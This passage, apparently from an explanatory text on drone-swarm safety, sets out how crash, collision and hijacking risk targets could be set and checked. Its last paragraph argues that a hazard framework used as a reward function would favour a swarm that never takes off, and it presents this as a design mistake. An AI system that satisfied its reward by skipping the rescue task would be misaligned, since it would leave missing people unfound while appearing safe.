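The limit for a single crash is nearly 400 times stricter than general aviation's accident rate, though many of those accidents are less serious than an uncontrolled crash. The collision limit is close to what jet transports achieve. Absolute limits avoid the question of which humans to compare with, but they are even harder to check. By the rule of three, showing that the single-crash limit is met would take 30 million flight hours without a crash, slightly more than all US general aviation flies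 in a year. A limit of 1 in 1 billion would take 3 billion hours, or about a century of that flying. Engineers therefore have to calculate such rates from the reliability of the parts, and the accuracy of the result depends on how completely they have listed what can go wrong.

The hijacking risk in the last row is also hard to measure, because an attacker chooses the moment and can take over every drone at once. Hijackings therefore don't happen at a steady rate, as random faults do. Years of safe flying would reveal little about the risk, and neither a human baseline nor a rate per hour describes it well. Attempts by hired experts to break in would be better evidence.

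The same framework classes a failure to find the missing person as minor and allows it once in 1,000 hours. That may be reasonable for a list of dangers the drones themselves create. Used as a reward function, it would repeat the mistake from the surgical case, because a swarm that stays on the ground has no crashes but doesn't find the missing person.
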